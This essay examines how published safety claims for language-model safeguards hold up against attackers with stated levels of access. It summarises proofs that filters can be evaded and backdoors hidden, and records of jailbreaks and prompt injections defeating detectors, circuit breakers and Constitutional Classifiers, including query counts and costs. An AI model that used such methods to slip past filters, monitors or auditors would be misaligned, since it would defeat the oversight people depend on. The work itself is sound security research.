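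In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Wolf, Wies and colleagues argued that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, a long enough prompt can bring it out. The attacker needs only TEXT access. However, the theorem is about the bare model and requires more than a non-zero probability of the behaviour.

Wolf and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved. Let w be the initial weight of the bad source. As the model reads a prompt, it updates the weights by Bayes's rule, so after sentences s₁ to sₙ the odds that it continues like the bad source are

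w / (1 − w) · Π P_bad(sᵢ | earlier text) / P_good(sᵢ | earlier text).

The attacker writes sentences that are more typical of the bad source. Suppose w is one in a million and each sentence triples the odds of the bad source. Those odds are better than even after 13 sentences and above 99 to 1 after 17. If safety training makes w a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only six or seven more sentences. Safety training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it therefore does little to stop this attacker.

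The result assumes that the two sources stay distinguishable however long the prompt gets. Without that assumption, the short version of the claim is false. For instance, if a model ignores its prompt and gives a harmful reply once in a million tries, that behaviour has a non-zero probability, but no prompt makes it more likely.

Real chat models respond to their prompts, but maybe not in the way the theorem needs. Training can make a model treat hostile text from a user as poor evidence about how the assistant should behave. An attacker with PREFILL fits the theorem better, because the model treats the attacker's words as its own. The proof also shows only that a suitable prompt exists, not how much work it takes to find one or whether it fits within the model's input limit.

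### Prompt filters that are weaker than the model

Operators often put a small, fast filter in front of a large model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can work. The attacker in the proof has TEXT and shares no secret with the model. The filter's designers can query the model but can't see its weights, and the filter runs much faster than the model.

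The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that anyone can make quickly but nobody can solve quickly, even with many computers. In the version that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed in 1996, the solver has to square a number t times in a row, modulo the product of two secret primes. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

As a small example, let n = 7 · 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver starts with r, squares ten times modulo 77, and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker knows that exponents can be reduced modulo (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the maker computes 2⁴ = 16 directly. With primes hundreds of digits long and t in the billions, the solver does enormously more work than the maker.

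The attack then works in four steps:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and uses its solution to encrypt a harmful request. The proof arranges for the puzzle and the encrypted request to look like random bits.
2. The attacker generates an innocent prompt with a public text generator, using these bits in place of the generator's random draws.
3. The filter reads the innocent prompt and lets it through.
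4. The model works out the bits from the wording of the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

The wording of a prompt can carry bits. If eight innocent prompts are equally likely and numbered from 000 to 111, sending prompt 101 conveys three bits. If the puzzle's bits look random, the attacker's prompts are as varied as an honest user's. A filter that could tell the two apart could also tell the puzzle from random bits, which it doesn't have time to do. It must therefore let the attacker's prompts through or block honest users' prompts about as often as the attacker's.

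The theorem behind Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) states that for every ordinary model there is another model, built for the proof, that no weaker filter can protect. This is narrower than the article's conclusion that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. The constructed model almost always behaves like the ordinary one on innocent prompts, but also has a special mode that looks for hidden puzzles. Nobody has shown that a deployed model does this.

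The theorem therefore refutes the claim that some fast filter, designed only by querying, can protect every possible model, but not an access-relative claim about a particular filter and a named release. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside party who can't inspect a model needs a filter that works whatever the model contains. That is a good reason to give auditors access to the weights, but the reply applies less to a company that trained the model itself and has no reason to think it decodes puzzles hidden in ordinary text.

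The formal theorem also covers only filters that run in less than about t^ε steps, for some unspecified ε below 1. If the model takes t = 10¹² steps and ε is 0.5, the filter can do only about a millionth of the model's work. The theorem does not establish what a filter with a tenth of the model's computation could do. In the 2025 version, the length of the hidden request also grows only with the logarithm of the security parameter, which is enough to pick a request from a list but not to write a detailed one.

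*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, concludes that "resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability". This doesn't follow from the theorem, which is about the time a filter spends on each prompt, not a company's whole safety budget. The theorem also doesn't show that a filter as powerful as the model would succeed.

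The 2026 paper also tests real filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2, a filter with 8 billion parameters, let through 34% of them, and ShieldGemma, with 2 billion, let through 79%. These failures are poor evidence for the theorem, because Llama Guard was larger than one of the models it protected, which had only 3 billion parameters. The filters probably missed the prompts because of gaps in their training.

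In an experiment closer to the theory, encrypting the same prompts with simple ciphers raised the share that Llama Guard let through to as much as 88%. A filter that can't decode a message may pass it to a model that can. An operator could block any prompt the filter can't decode, just as a provider can reject enciphered training data, but this wouldn't stop the theorem's attacker, whose prompts look like ordinary text.

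### Output filters

The attack on prompt filters produces a harmful reply in plain text, which an output filter might catch. Ball and colleagues therefore proved a separate theorem about output filters. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, but it allows the filter to be more powerful than the model.

The proof reuses the same trick. It starts with a model M and a harm measure H, which scores each output by the harm it eventually does. Ball and colleagues construct a new model M′ that hides a puzzle and an encrypted harmful message in the wording of innocent replies. They also define a new measure H′, which recovers the message and scores the reply by that message. A filter can't distinguish the replies of M′ from those of M without solving the puzzle, so it can't block one model's replies without blocking the other's.

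Villa and colleagues stress that the theorem changes both the model and the meaning of harm. In their reading, M′ and H′ communicate through a hidden channel that the filter can't detect. They add that this system violates their completeness condition, because replies that were acceptable under the old definition become harmful under the new one.

The objection is right about any deployed model whose operator has already defined harm. The theorem leaves open whether a good output filter exists for that model and that definition. But H′ isn't always artificial. If a reply contains encrypted instructions for a weapon and the reader can decrypt them, most people would call the reply harmful.

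Whether any reader could decrypt them depends on the puzzle. In the formal theorem, solving it takes 2^λ squarings, where λ is the security parameter. With λ at 128, nobody could finish, so the reply would be harmful only because H′ defines it as harmful. Ball and colleagues note that a smaller puzzle also works. A patient reader could solve that one, but the theorem would then cover only filters that run in much less time than the reader needs.

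A TEXT attacker can't swap M for M′, but an attacker with TUNE may be able to build something like M′. The fine-tuning attack by Davies and colleagues is a simpler version that uses a secret code instead of a puzzle. The output-filter theorem is therefore more worrying for a provider that sells fine-tuning than for one that serves only its own model.

### Combining a generator with a checker

Villa and colleagues also proved a positive result about systems with two parts, a generator and a checker. The generator, which they call the "creative" oracle, writes a reply. The checker, the "boring" oracle, reads the prompt and the reply and accepts or rejects the reply. The system returns the reply if the checker accepts it and an empty result otherwise. Typically the generator is responsible for usefulness and the checker for harmlessness.

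Let p_g and p_c be the probabilities that the generator and the checker do their jobs with no attacker present. Let ε_g and ε_c be the most that an attacker can add to their failure rates. The theorem gives

Pr[attacker wins] ≤ (1 − p_g + ε_g) + (1 − p_c + ε_c).

The proof turns an attacker on the whole system into an attacker on each of its two parts by simulating the other part. The whole system fails only if at least one part fails, so its failure rate is at most the sum of theirs. If each part fails 1% of the time and an attacker can raise that to at most 2%, the attacker wins at most 4% of the time. The bound holds for any access the attacker has in the game, as long as both parts are secure against an attacker with that access.

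The proof sketch does not cover one case. Suppose a user asks a harmless question and the generator gives a correct but insulting answer. The generator has been useful and the checker is right to reject the answer, but the user gets an empty reply. If this happened every time, both parts would meet their own standards perfectly and the system would never answer anything. The theorem needs the extra condition that an empty reply is acceptable whenever the checker is right to reject. That condition is reasonable for harmful requests, but for harmless ones the generator has to be both useful and harmless without the checker's help.

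For harm alone, a simpler bound is enough, because the system returns a harmful reply only if the checker accepts one. With a good enough checker, the system would be safe even if the generator complied with every harmful request. The only difficulty is bounding the checker's errors. Its accuracy on ordinary traffic isn't enough for this, because an attacker can choose prompts that lead the generator to write harmful replies the checker wrongly accepts.

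No published proof seems to give such a bound for a checker that reads free-form text. Erase-and-check covers only added tokens. A developer can put a measured error rate into the formula, but if the measurement missed the best attack, the result will be too low. A bound on each reply also doesn't limit what an attacker can learn by combining many harmless replies.

The composition theorem assumes a secure checker, so it is compatible with the impossibility result for output filters. Ball and colleagues show that no efficient secure checker exists for some generators and definitions of harm. Villa and colleagues accept that a checker may have to be about as complex as the generator.

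### An attacker who trains the model

Someone who trains the whole model has more power than an attacker with TUNE, because under TUNE the provider controls the training method and can inspect the result. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes a company that builds a machine learning system for a client, hides a backdoor in it and sells the key to the highest bidder. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that such a backdoor can be impossible to find in practice.

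In the most general construction, the trainer takes a normal classifier, such as one that approves or rejects loans, and adds a check for a valid digital signature hidden in small details of the application. If the application contains one, the classifier gives whichever answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original.

To detect the backdoor, an auditor who can only query the classifier would have to find an input on which its output differs from the original's. Any such input contains a valid signature, so finding one without the private key means forging a signature. Detecting the backdoor by querying is therefore as hard as breaking the signature scheme. The backdoor can be added to any classifier, but an auditor who can read the code might notice the signature check.

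Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from an auditor with full access to the weights. These constructions need stronger assumptions and cover only certain simple networks whose first layer is random, so the proof doesn't extend to large language models. The trainer draws the first layer from a slightly altered distribution, which nobody can efficiently distinguish from the proper one if a problem related to lattice cryptography is hard.

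Ball and colleagues have a comparable result for language model prompts. If the trainer builds a model that holds a private decryption key, anyone with the matching public key can hide a harmful request in an innocent prompt. Provided secure public-key encryption exists, no polynomial-time filter can detect the request, even one more powerful than the model. Their result for filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them relies on a hidden watermark that survives the rewriting, and it requires the attacker and the model to share a secret key.

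Thousands of hours of testing such a model with TEXT could find nothing, and the resulting bound might be correct for every attacker without the key, but anyone with the key would succeed on the first attempt. Anyone making a claim based on outside testing should therefore say who trained the model and whether the claim relies on trusting them.

Erase-and-check gives some protection even if the classifier inside it has a backdoor. The proof relies only on the classifier's accuracy on plain requests, so it holds for a backdoor that the attacker triggers by appending up to d tokens. If the trigger is a typical digital signature of 512 bits, d must be at least 31 with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who works the signature into the wording of the request.

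## Published robustness claims restated with a named attacker

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK's AISI says that breaking a language model looks very easy on social media and perhaps very hard in some company papers. Both can be accurate, because the attackers differ in access, budget and what they count as success. When a robustness claim names the attacker, it is much easier to tell whether a later attack contradicts the claim.

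By monotonicity, failed attacks support a claim only about attackers with no more access, knowledge or budget than the testers had, and a successful attack refutes a claim only if the claim allows the attacker everything the attack used. An attack that reads token probabilities therefore does not refute a claim about TEXT attackers, at least until somebody publishes the prompt it found, because any TEXT attacker can then send that prompt.

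The ten claims below cover all five kinds of access. Each kind has at least one claim by the developers of a defence, and TEXT and WEIGHTS each also have a claim that has survived so far. One entry is an official assurance without numbers. No published source gives these restatements or verdicts. The claims aren't a random sample, so the share of broken ones doesn't show how often defences fail in general.

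Three of the claims are older. Circuit breakers (2024) train a model so that its internal state becomes useless once it starts to produce harmful text. R2D2 (2024) is an open model trained against GCG, an automated attack that uses a model's gradients to choose a string of tokens. Its developers said the training made models much more robust to a wide range of attacks. In August 2023, OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo and said it screened training data to preserve the model's safety features.

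| Defence | Restated claim | Left unspecified | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check (2023) | TEXT, unlimited computation: adding up to d tokens after a request never lowers average detection below the rate for plain requests | Nothing essential | Holds as stated |
| Constitutional Classifiers, prototype (2025) | TEXT, two months: no single technique gets all ten target questions answered in half the detail of an unguarded model | Chance of success, work per attacker | Holds for a narrower attacker: bounty hunters like those tested |
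| Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | TEXT: no single technique gets all eight target questions answered in half the detail of an unguarded model | Chance of success, work per attacker | Holds for a narrower attacker: human testers like those hired |
| Safeguards on Claude Fable 5 (2026) | Presumably TEXT: the safeguards are extraordinarily strong | Budget, harm predicate, bound | Untestable |
| BSAFE (2025) | PREFILL, weights known, special tokens barred: 5.7% of prefills succeed | Attempts per request, work spent on finding prefills | Holds for a narrower attacker: one fixed prefill per request |
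| R2D2 (2024) | PROBS: attacks on the prompt seldom succeed | Budget, bound for untested attacks | Broken |
| OpenAI's data screening (2023) | TUNE: fine-tuned copies keep the original's refusals | Budget, harm predicate, bound | Broken |
| Circuit breakers (2024) | PREFILL, or WEIGHTS used to craft inputs: attacks on Llama 3 8B succeed 3.8% of the time on average | Budget, bound for the best attack | Broken |
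| TAR (2024) | WEIGHTS, hundreds of training steps: fine-tuning does not restore the restricted behaviour | Number of runs, bound for untested attacks | Broken |
| *Deep Ignorance* (2025) | WEIGHTS, 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens: fine-tuning does not restore the filtered knowledge | Number of runs, chance of success | Holds as stated |

The two claims that hold as stated are also among the most limited. The erase-and-check claim limits what the attacker may add to a prompt, and the *Deep Ignorance* claim limits how long the attacker may train. The developers stated these limits, so an attack that succeeds by paraphrasing the prompt or training for longer doesn't contradict either claim.

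R2D2 withstood GCG, which needs WEIGHTS, but not an attack that needs less access. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, broke R2D2 on 100% of requests, as judged by GPT-4, with a random search guided by log probabilities, which needs only PROBS. A WEIGHTS attacker could have run the same search, so R2D2's resistance to GCG reflected a limit of GCG more than the strength of the model.

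### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest re-examination of published defences. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 defences, each with a method chosen for it. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

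Two of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the tests of the other ten used prompt injection. They work in four ways:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a protective text found by optimisation.
- Circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign change the model through further training.
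- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that look for malicious text.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads the suspicious text, and treats a failure as a sign of tampering. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions.

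In most of the prompt injection tests, a language model proposed a malicious text, received feedback on how the system reacted, and tried again, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The table compares this search with a fixed attack template from AgentDojo, a public test of AI agents. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except the last, because MetaSecAlign is itself a model. The median covers only scenarios in which the search succeeded.

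| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The attack on Spotlighting took a median of 14 queries. Anyone could send that many in an afternoon, so the claim that Spotlighting is robust fails under any reasonable query budget. PIGuard did best, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% without a defence to 39%.

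With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the fixed attack never worked, even without a defence, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Spotlighting reduced that to 47% and PIGuard to 49%, so some defences seem to help a model that is already harder to attack. The search's results varied a lot from run to run, though, and an attacker could repeat it.

Against the other four defences, Nasr and colleagues used an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. In each session it had five tries at a target and received a score after each one. It succeeded against RPO 98% of the time, and against circuit breakers and StruQ every time. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. The trained attacker got past it and made the underlying model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

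#### Which results refute the original claims

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access that correspond closely to WEIGHTS, PROBS and TEXT, but they don't sort their 12 results by whether the attacker stayed within each defence's original threat model. Their descriptions of the defences and attacks allow a rough sorting.

| Defences | What the attack used | Against the original threat model |
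|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, MetaSecAlign | The system's visible responses | Broken within it |
| Circuit breakers | Probabilities of a chosen harmful reply | Broken within it, since the developers had also claimed robustness to WEIGHTS |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard | The detector's confidence score | Broken within it if the attacker can download the detector |
| Model Armor | The confidence score of a proprietary detector | Outside it if the operator hides the score |
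| RPO, StruQ | Probabilities of a chosen reply and, for RPO, also gradients | Outside it if the claim covers only TEXT |
| Data Sentinel | Probabilities, including that of the secret key | Partly outside it |
| MELON | Visible responses, with and without knowledge of the defence | Broken within it, and worse outside |

PROBS alone usually doesn't give an attacker the probability of a chosen reply. A service that reports probabilities only for text the model wrote won't score a sentence the model would never write. The attacker needs either PREFILL as well as PROBS, or a copy of the model.

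MELON is the clearest case because Nasr and colleagues tested it against attackers with and without knowledge of the defence. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, their attack search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without that knowledge and in 95% with access to the paper and code. Secrecy therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but the defence failed even when it was secret. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the design should be public anyway. The hidden request in MELON's second run could serve as a secret key, but a weak one, because an attacker who knows roughly what kind of request it is can write text that causes no suspicious behaviour in that run.

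The attack's score against Data Sentinel depended on the secret key, so a strict reader could say that the attacker had information the defence withholds. But the winning text redefines the task without mentioning any key, and would probably work against a new key.

A contest with $20,000 in prizes drew more than 500 participants. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which model they faced or whether a defence was running, and they received no detector scores. They still broke every challenge. On 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the participants together succeeded on all 29 and the search on 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 reached 75%.

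The contest's rates per attempt are harder to interpret. On one Gemini model, attempts succeeded more often with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), probably because different people tried the two versions, or people tried one after practising on the other. MELON cut the rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%, a large improvement against an attacker who gets only one attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made about 750 of them would still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

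### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced circuit breakers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Refusal training mostly affects how a reply opens, whereas circuit breakers act on the model's internal state while it writes harmful text, regardless of how the text began.

Training uses a collection of harmful replies and a collection of ordinary ones. Let h₀(x) be the original model's internal state on text x, and h(x) the state of the model in training. In simplified form, training minimises

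c₁ · max(0, cos(h(x_harmful), h₀(x_harmful))) + c₂ · ‖h(x_ordinary) − h₀(x_ordinary)‖.

The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the model's state on harmful text away from the state that used to produce it, and the second keeps its state on ordinary text the same. A model that starts a harmful reply should then produce nonsense. Because the method needs no examples of attacks, its developers expected it to work against attacks they hadn't seen.

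The results were impressive for the time. The attack success rate, averaged over a range of attacks, fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. The tests included prefills and attacks on the input embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts each token. Only an attacker with WEIGHTS can change those directly, and few defences were tested against attackers that strong. But an average over attacks can't serve as the bound in a security claim.

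Three later results contradicted the claim, each with different access.

People with only TEXT access broke circuit breakers by spreading their requests over several messages. In the 2024 study, whose targets included a circuit-breaker model, human multi-turn attacks succeeded on more than 70% of requests. The original tests of circuit breakers used single-turn and automated attacks.

Also in 2024, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler repeated the attack on the input embeddings with a few simple changes and reached a 100% success rate, more than 80 percentage points above the original evaluation. This attack is within the threat model, since the developers had tested a weaker version of it. It does not directly affect a hosted service, because the altered embeddings do not correspond to any text a customer could type.

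The third result is the 100% attack success rate that Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025. Their attacker used probabilities to search for the attack, but the result was ordinary text that anyone could send. Of the three attacks, only the embedding attack needs WEIGHTS when it is used. The claim therefore fails against both weak and strong attackers, though the method probably still makes older automated attacks harder.

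### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have the longest public record of any language model safeguard, and people often mix up parts of that record. Several versions exist, and "no universal jailbreak" is true of only some tests.

#### The original bounty and the public demonstration

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the prototype, which put one classifier on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prompts and another on its replies. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it over two months, and 183 actively took part. It offered them up to $15,000 for a single technique that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic told them how the system was built. For most of the programme, it also told them which answers had passed and let them try once more, which is more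 help than a real attacker would get.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. If each tester had the same chance of success, the failure of all 183 would put that chance below about 1.6% with 95% confidence. The testers worked an estimated 26 hours each on average, so the bound applies to an attacker with roughly that much time and similar skill.

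Whether a report counts as a universal jailbreak depends on the harm predicate. In nine reports, the model answered more than six of the ten questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give. These are universal jailbreaks if "universal" means a majority of questions at that level of detail, but not if it means all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as an unguarded model, the model answered no more than five questions in any report. They also found that the most successful attacks had mainly exploited the grading, for example by making the model write at great length until it had mentioned enough of the expected terms.

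The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and in February 2025 it put a system of this kind online for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's account, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak.

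This doesn't show that the later version was weaker. If the two versions were equally robust and each participant had a 1 in 339 chance of success, all 183 testers of the prototype would still fail about 58% of the time. The conditions also differed. Participants in the demonstration got immediate feedback from an automated grader on whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a real service it could have studied the attacks and responded.

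#### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues later had testers attack four designs, including their own implementation of the older pair of classifiers. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the programme |
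|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers reported that the four universal jailbreaks of the older design took an average of 27 hours each. One common weakness was that the classifier on the reply had no access to the prompt, so an attacker could use the prompt to set up a code for the model's reply. Such tricks also made the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two of the attacks.

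Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as the most robust of the four. It has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, but the numbers are too small to establish the ranking. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage version, 198,000 queries would turn up at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. Even at the older pair's rate, that would happen about 12% of the time. The paper shows more convincingly that the final system needs much less compute to run, without an obvious loss of robustness.

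#### Automated attacks with TEXT access

In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that no red-teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak of the new system. A month later, AISI published an automated attack that needed only TEXT. The paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026), describes software that received only whether the classifier had blocked each query. From those results, the software built a piece of text that made the classifier miss harmful biology questions, including ones not used in the search. A simple jailbreak that people had already found got past the model's own refusals.

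UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports an attack on the classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as of November 27, 2025, four days before Anthropic began its trial run of the final system on real traffic. The attack therefore refutes a claim about the safeguards then in service, but does not by itself refute the claim about the final system. It cost about $330 and used about 660,000 queries. Scores on the unseen questions rose from zero to 25.5% on average, and to 68% with some further prompting. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. A similar attack on the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $210.

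The $330 figure understates the resources the attack requires, because AISI's method took months to develop. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The attack on GPT-5 also ran on accounts that OpenAI had exempted from bans, and the method triggers many flags. Suppose half of 660,000 queries are flagged, the operator closes an account after 100 flags, and a new account costs $20. The attacker would then need 3,300 accounts, costing $66,000. An attacker with $330 can refute a claim about the classifier alone, but a claim about a safeguarded system with strict account rules might hold against a budget 100 times as large.

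The later *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) applied the same attack to 25 harmful biology prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and scored the exchanges with Anthropic's latest deployed biology classifier. Between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past the classifier, and the models lost less than 5% of their ability. Older jailbreaks often made the model too confused to be useful, which gave the defender some protection even when the filter failed, but this attack leaves the defender without that protection. The claim for Constitutional Classifiers++ therefore holds for people like the hired testers, who made 198,000 attempts between them, but probably not for one attacker with good software and several hundred thousand queries.

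AISI recommends that operators look for patterns across many queries, but whether that works depends on what the operator can see. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) argues that grouping similar queries and judging each group as a whole won't stop iterative jailbreaks. The paper assumes that the defender sees a stream of queries but not which accounts sent them. A company that serves its own model has that information, so the argument doesn't rule out monitoring by account.

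### What a benchmark leaves out

Benchmarks that rank many defences also have an access set, which readers can easily miss. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, compare 13 attacks and five defences. They argue that attack success rate alone gives a poor picture, so they also measure properties such as how stable an attack is from run to run and how well it transfers between models. They use seven measures for attacks, three for defences and four for the automated judges.

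All those measures concern attacks on the prompt. Xu and colleagues exclude attackers who can fine-tune the model or prefill its replies because they want to study jailbreaks arising from the model's own behaviour. That's a legitimate choice for research, but it means the rankings contain no information about PREFILL or TUNE, so a company that offers either interface can't use them to choose a defence. In the prefill tests on Qwen3 models, for instance, the 30B version looked much safer than the 8B version without prefill but barely safer with it.

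The benchmark includes "white-box" attackers, who see the model's parameters and gradients but may use them only to write better prompts. "Robust to white-box attacks" here therefore means robust to prompts designed with the help of the weights. An attacker who holds the weights of an open model can also retrain it, and no defence in the ranking has been tested against that attacker.

The categories here also fail to distinguish PROBS. Xu and colleagues list the random search of Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion as a black-box attack, although it is guided by log probabilities. In its original form, that search would not work against a service that returns only text, so the search's success rate shouldn't count against such a service.

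### Evidence for each kind of claim

Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can't prove a defence is robust and can only fail to prove it is broken. This is true of claims about every possible attacker. A claim with a stated budget and bound is narrower, and testing can support it if the testers have at least the access and resources the claim allows the attacker.

| Claim about | Evidence that would support it |
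|---|---|
| TEXT | Many independent searches, by people and software, that adapt to the defence and use the full query budget |
| PREFILL | The same, with openings written for this particular model as well as generic ones |
| PROBS | Searches guided by every probability the interface reveals, with logit bias if customers have it |
| TUNE | Tests of copies tuned on harmless, disguised and openly harmful data, with the provider's filters running |
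| WEIGHTS | The worst result of many attempts to alter the model, by a capable team, with the cost of each |
| Every attacker of a stated kind | A proof, and measurements showing that its assumptions hold for the system |

The unit of evidence, such as a tester or an attempt, matters as much as the amount. Sharma and colleagues' 183 testers, who worked an estimated 4,720 hours in total, support a bound for one tester but not for one attacker who works 4,720 hours, because that attacker would learn along the way. Similarly, FAR.AI's 1,000 failed combinations support a bound for an attacker who draws at random from the same pool. A developer who wants to make a claim about one persistent attacker has to pay several testers to each attack the model persistently.

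When testers get extra help and still fail to break a system, their failure is stronger evidence that the system is robust. Anthropic strengthened its evidence in this way by telling its testers which answers had passed. But when testers succeed with extra help, their success is weaker evidence that attackers without that help could do the same. For example, AISI tested GPT-5 without the risk of account bans, which matters for a claim about the service but not for one about the classifier. Publishing the testers' access and privileges takes little effort and lets readers take them into account.

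Outsiders also need continued access to the version a claim covers, or they can't test the claim against new attacks. Nobody outside Anthropic can now check the prototype's result, because the company replaced the prototype. A developer could keep old versions available to a few testers for this purpose.

### How much access auditors need

The table of evidence implies that an outside auditor with only TEXT can support very few claims. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They distinguish query access from white-box access (weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning) and from what they call outside-the-box access (documents, code, training data and the developer's internal test results).

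"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that white-box access lets auditors run stronger attacks, look for the causes of a failure, and find out what a model can do once its refusals are trained away. Documents help auditors decide where to look. An auditor who could only prompt gpt-oss might have reported that it scored zero on questions about biological threats, though that score reflected only its refusals.

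White-box access is useful even for a claim about TEXT. An auditor can search with gradients or probabilities, then check whether the resulting prompt works through the ordinary interface. If the auditor finds no working prompt, that is also better evidence for the claim, because the auditor had more access than the attacker in the claim. AISI's attack on Constitutional Classifiers shows that query access is sometimes enough to refute a claim, but the attack took 660,000 queries. Many auditors would have run out of money, time or patience before then and reported that they found nothing.

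Developers can reply that wider access creates risks of its own. Every additional person or computer with access to the weights is another route for theft, and documents about training contain commercial secrets that an auditor might disclose, deliberately or not. In the earlier example of weight theft, the total risk was 2.98%. If an audit raised the chance of theft from 2% to 2.5%, the total would rise to about 3.5%. Fixes resulting from the audit would have to halve the success rate of attacks made without the weights to bring the total back to about 2.98%.

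That is a good argument against giving auditors a copy of the weights, but a weaker one against letting them use the weights. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards. An auditor can submit experiments through a restricted interface, work on the developer's premises, or sign a contract with penalties for disclosure. A restricted interface could let the auditor prefill replies, read probabilities and fine-tune copies without downloading the weights. These measures reduce the added chance of theft, though they cost money and leave the developer in control of what the auditor can run.

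Commercial secrecy is harder to accommodate because the developer benefits from calling inconvenient information secret. At a minimum, Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their access and methods. Such disclosure reveals almost nothing of commercial value and stops a developer from presenting a week of prompting as an examination of the whole system.
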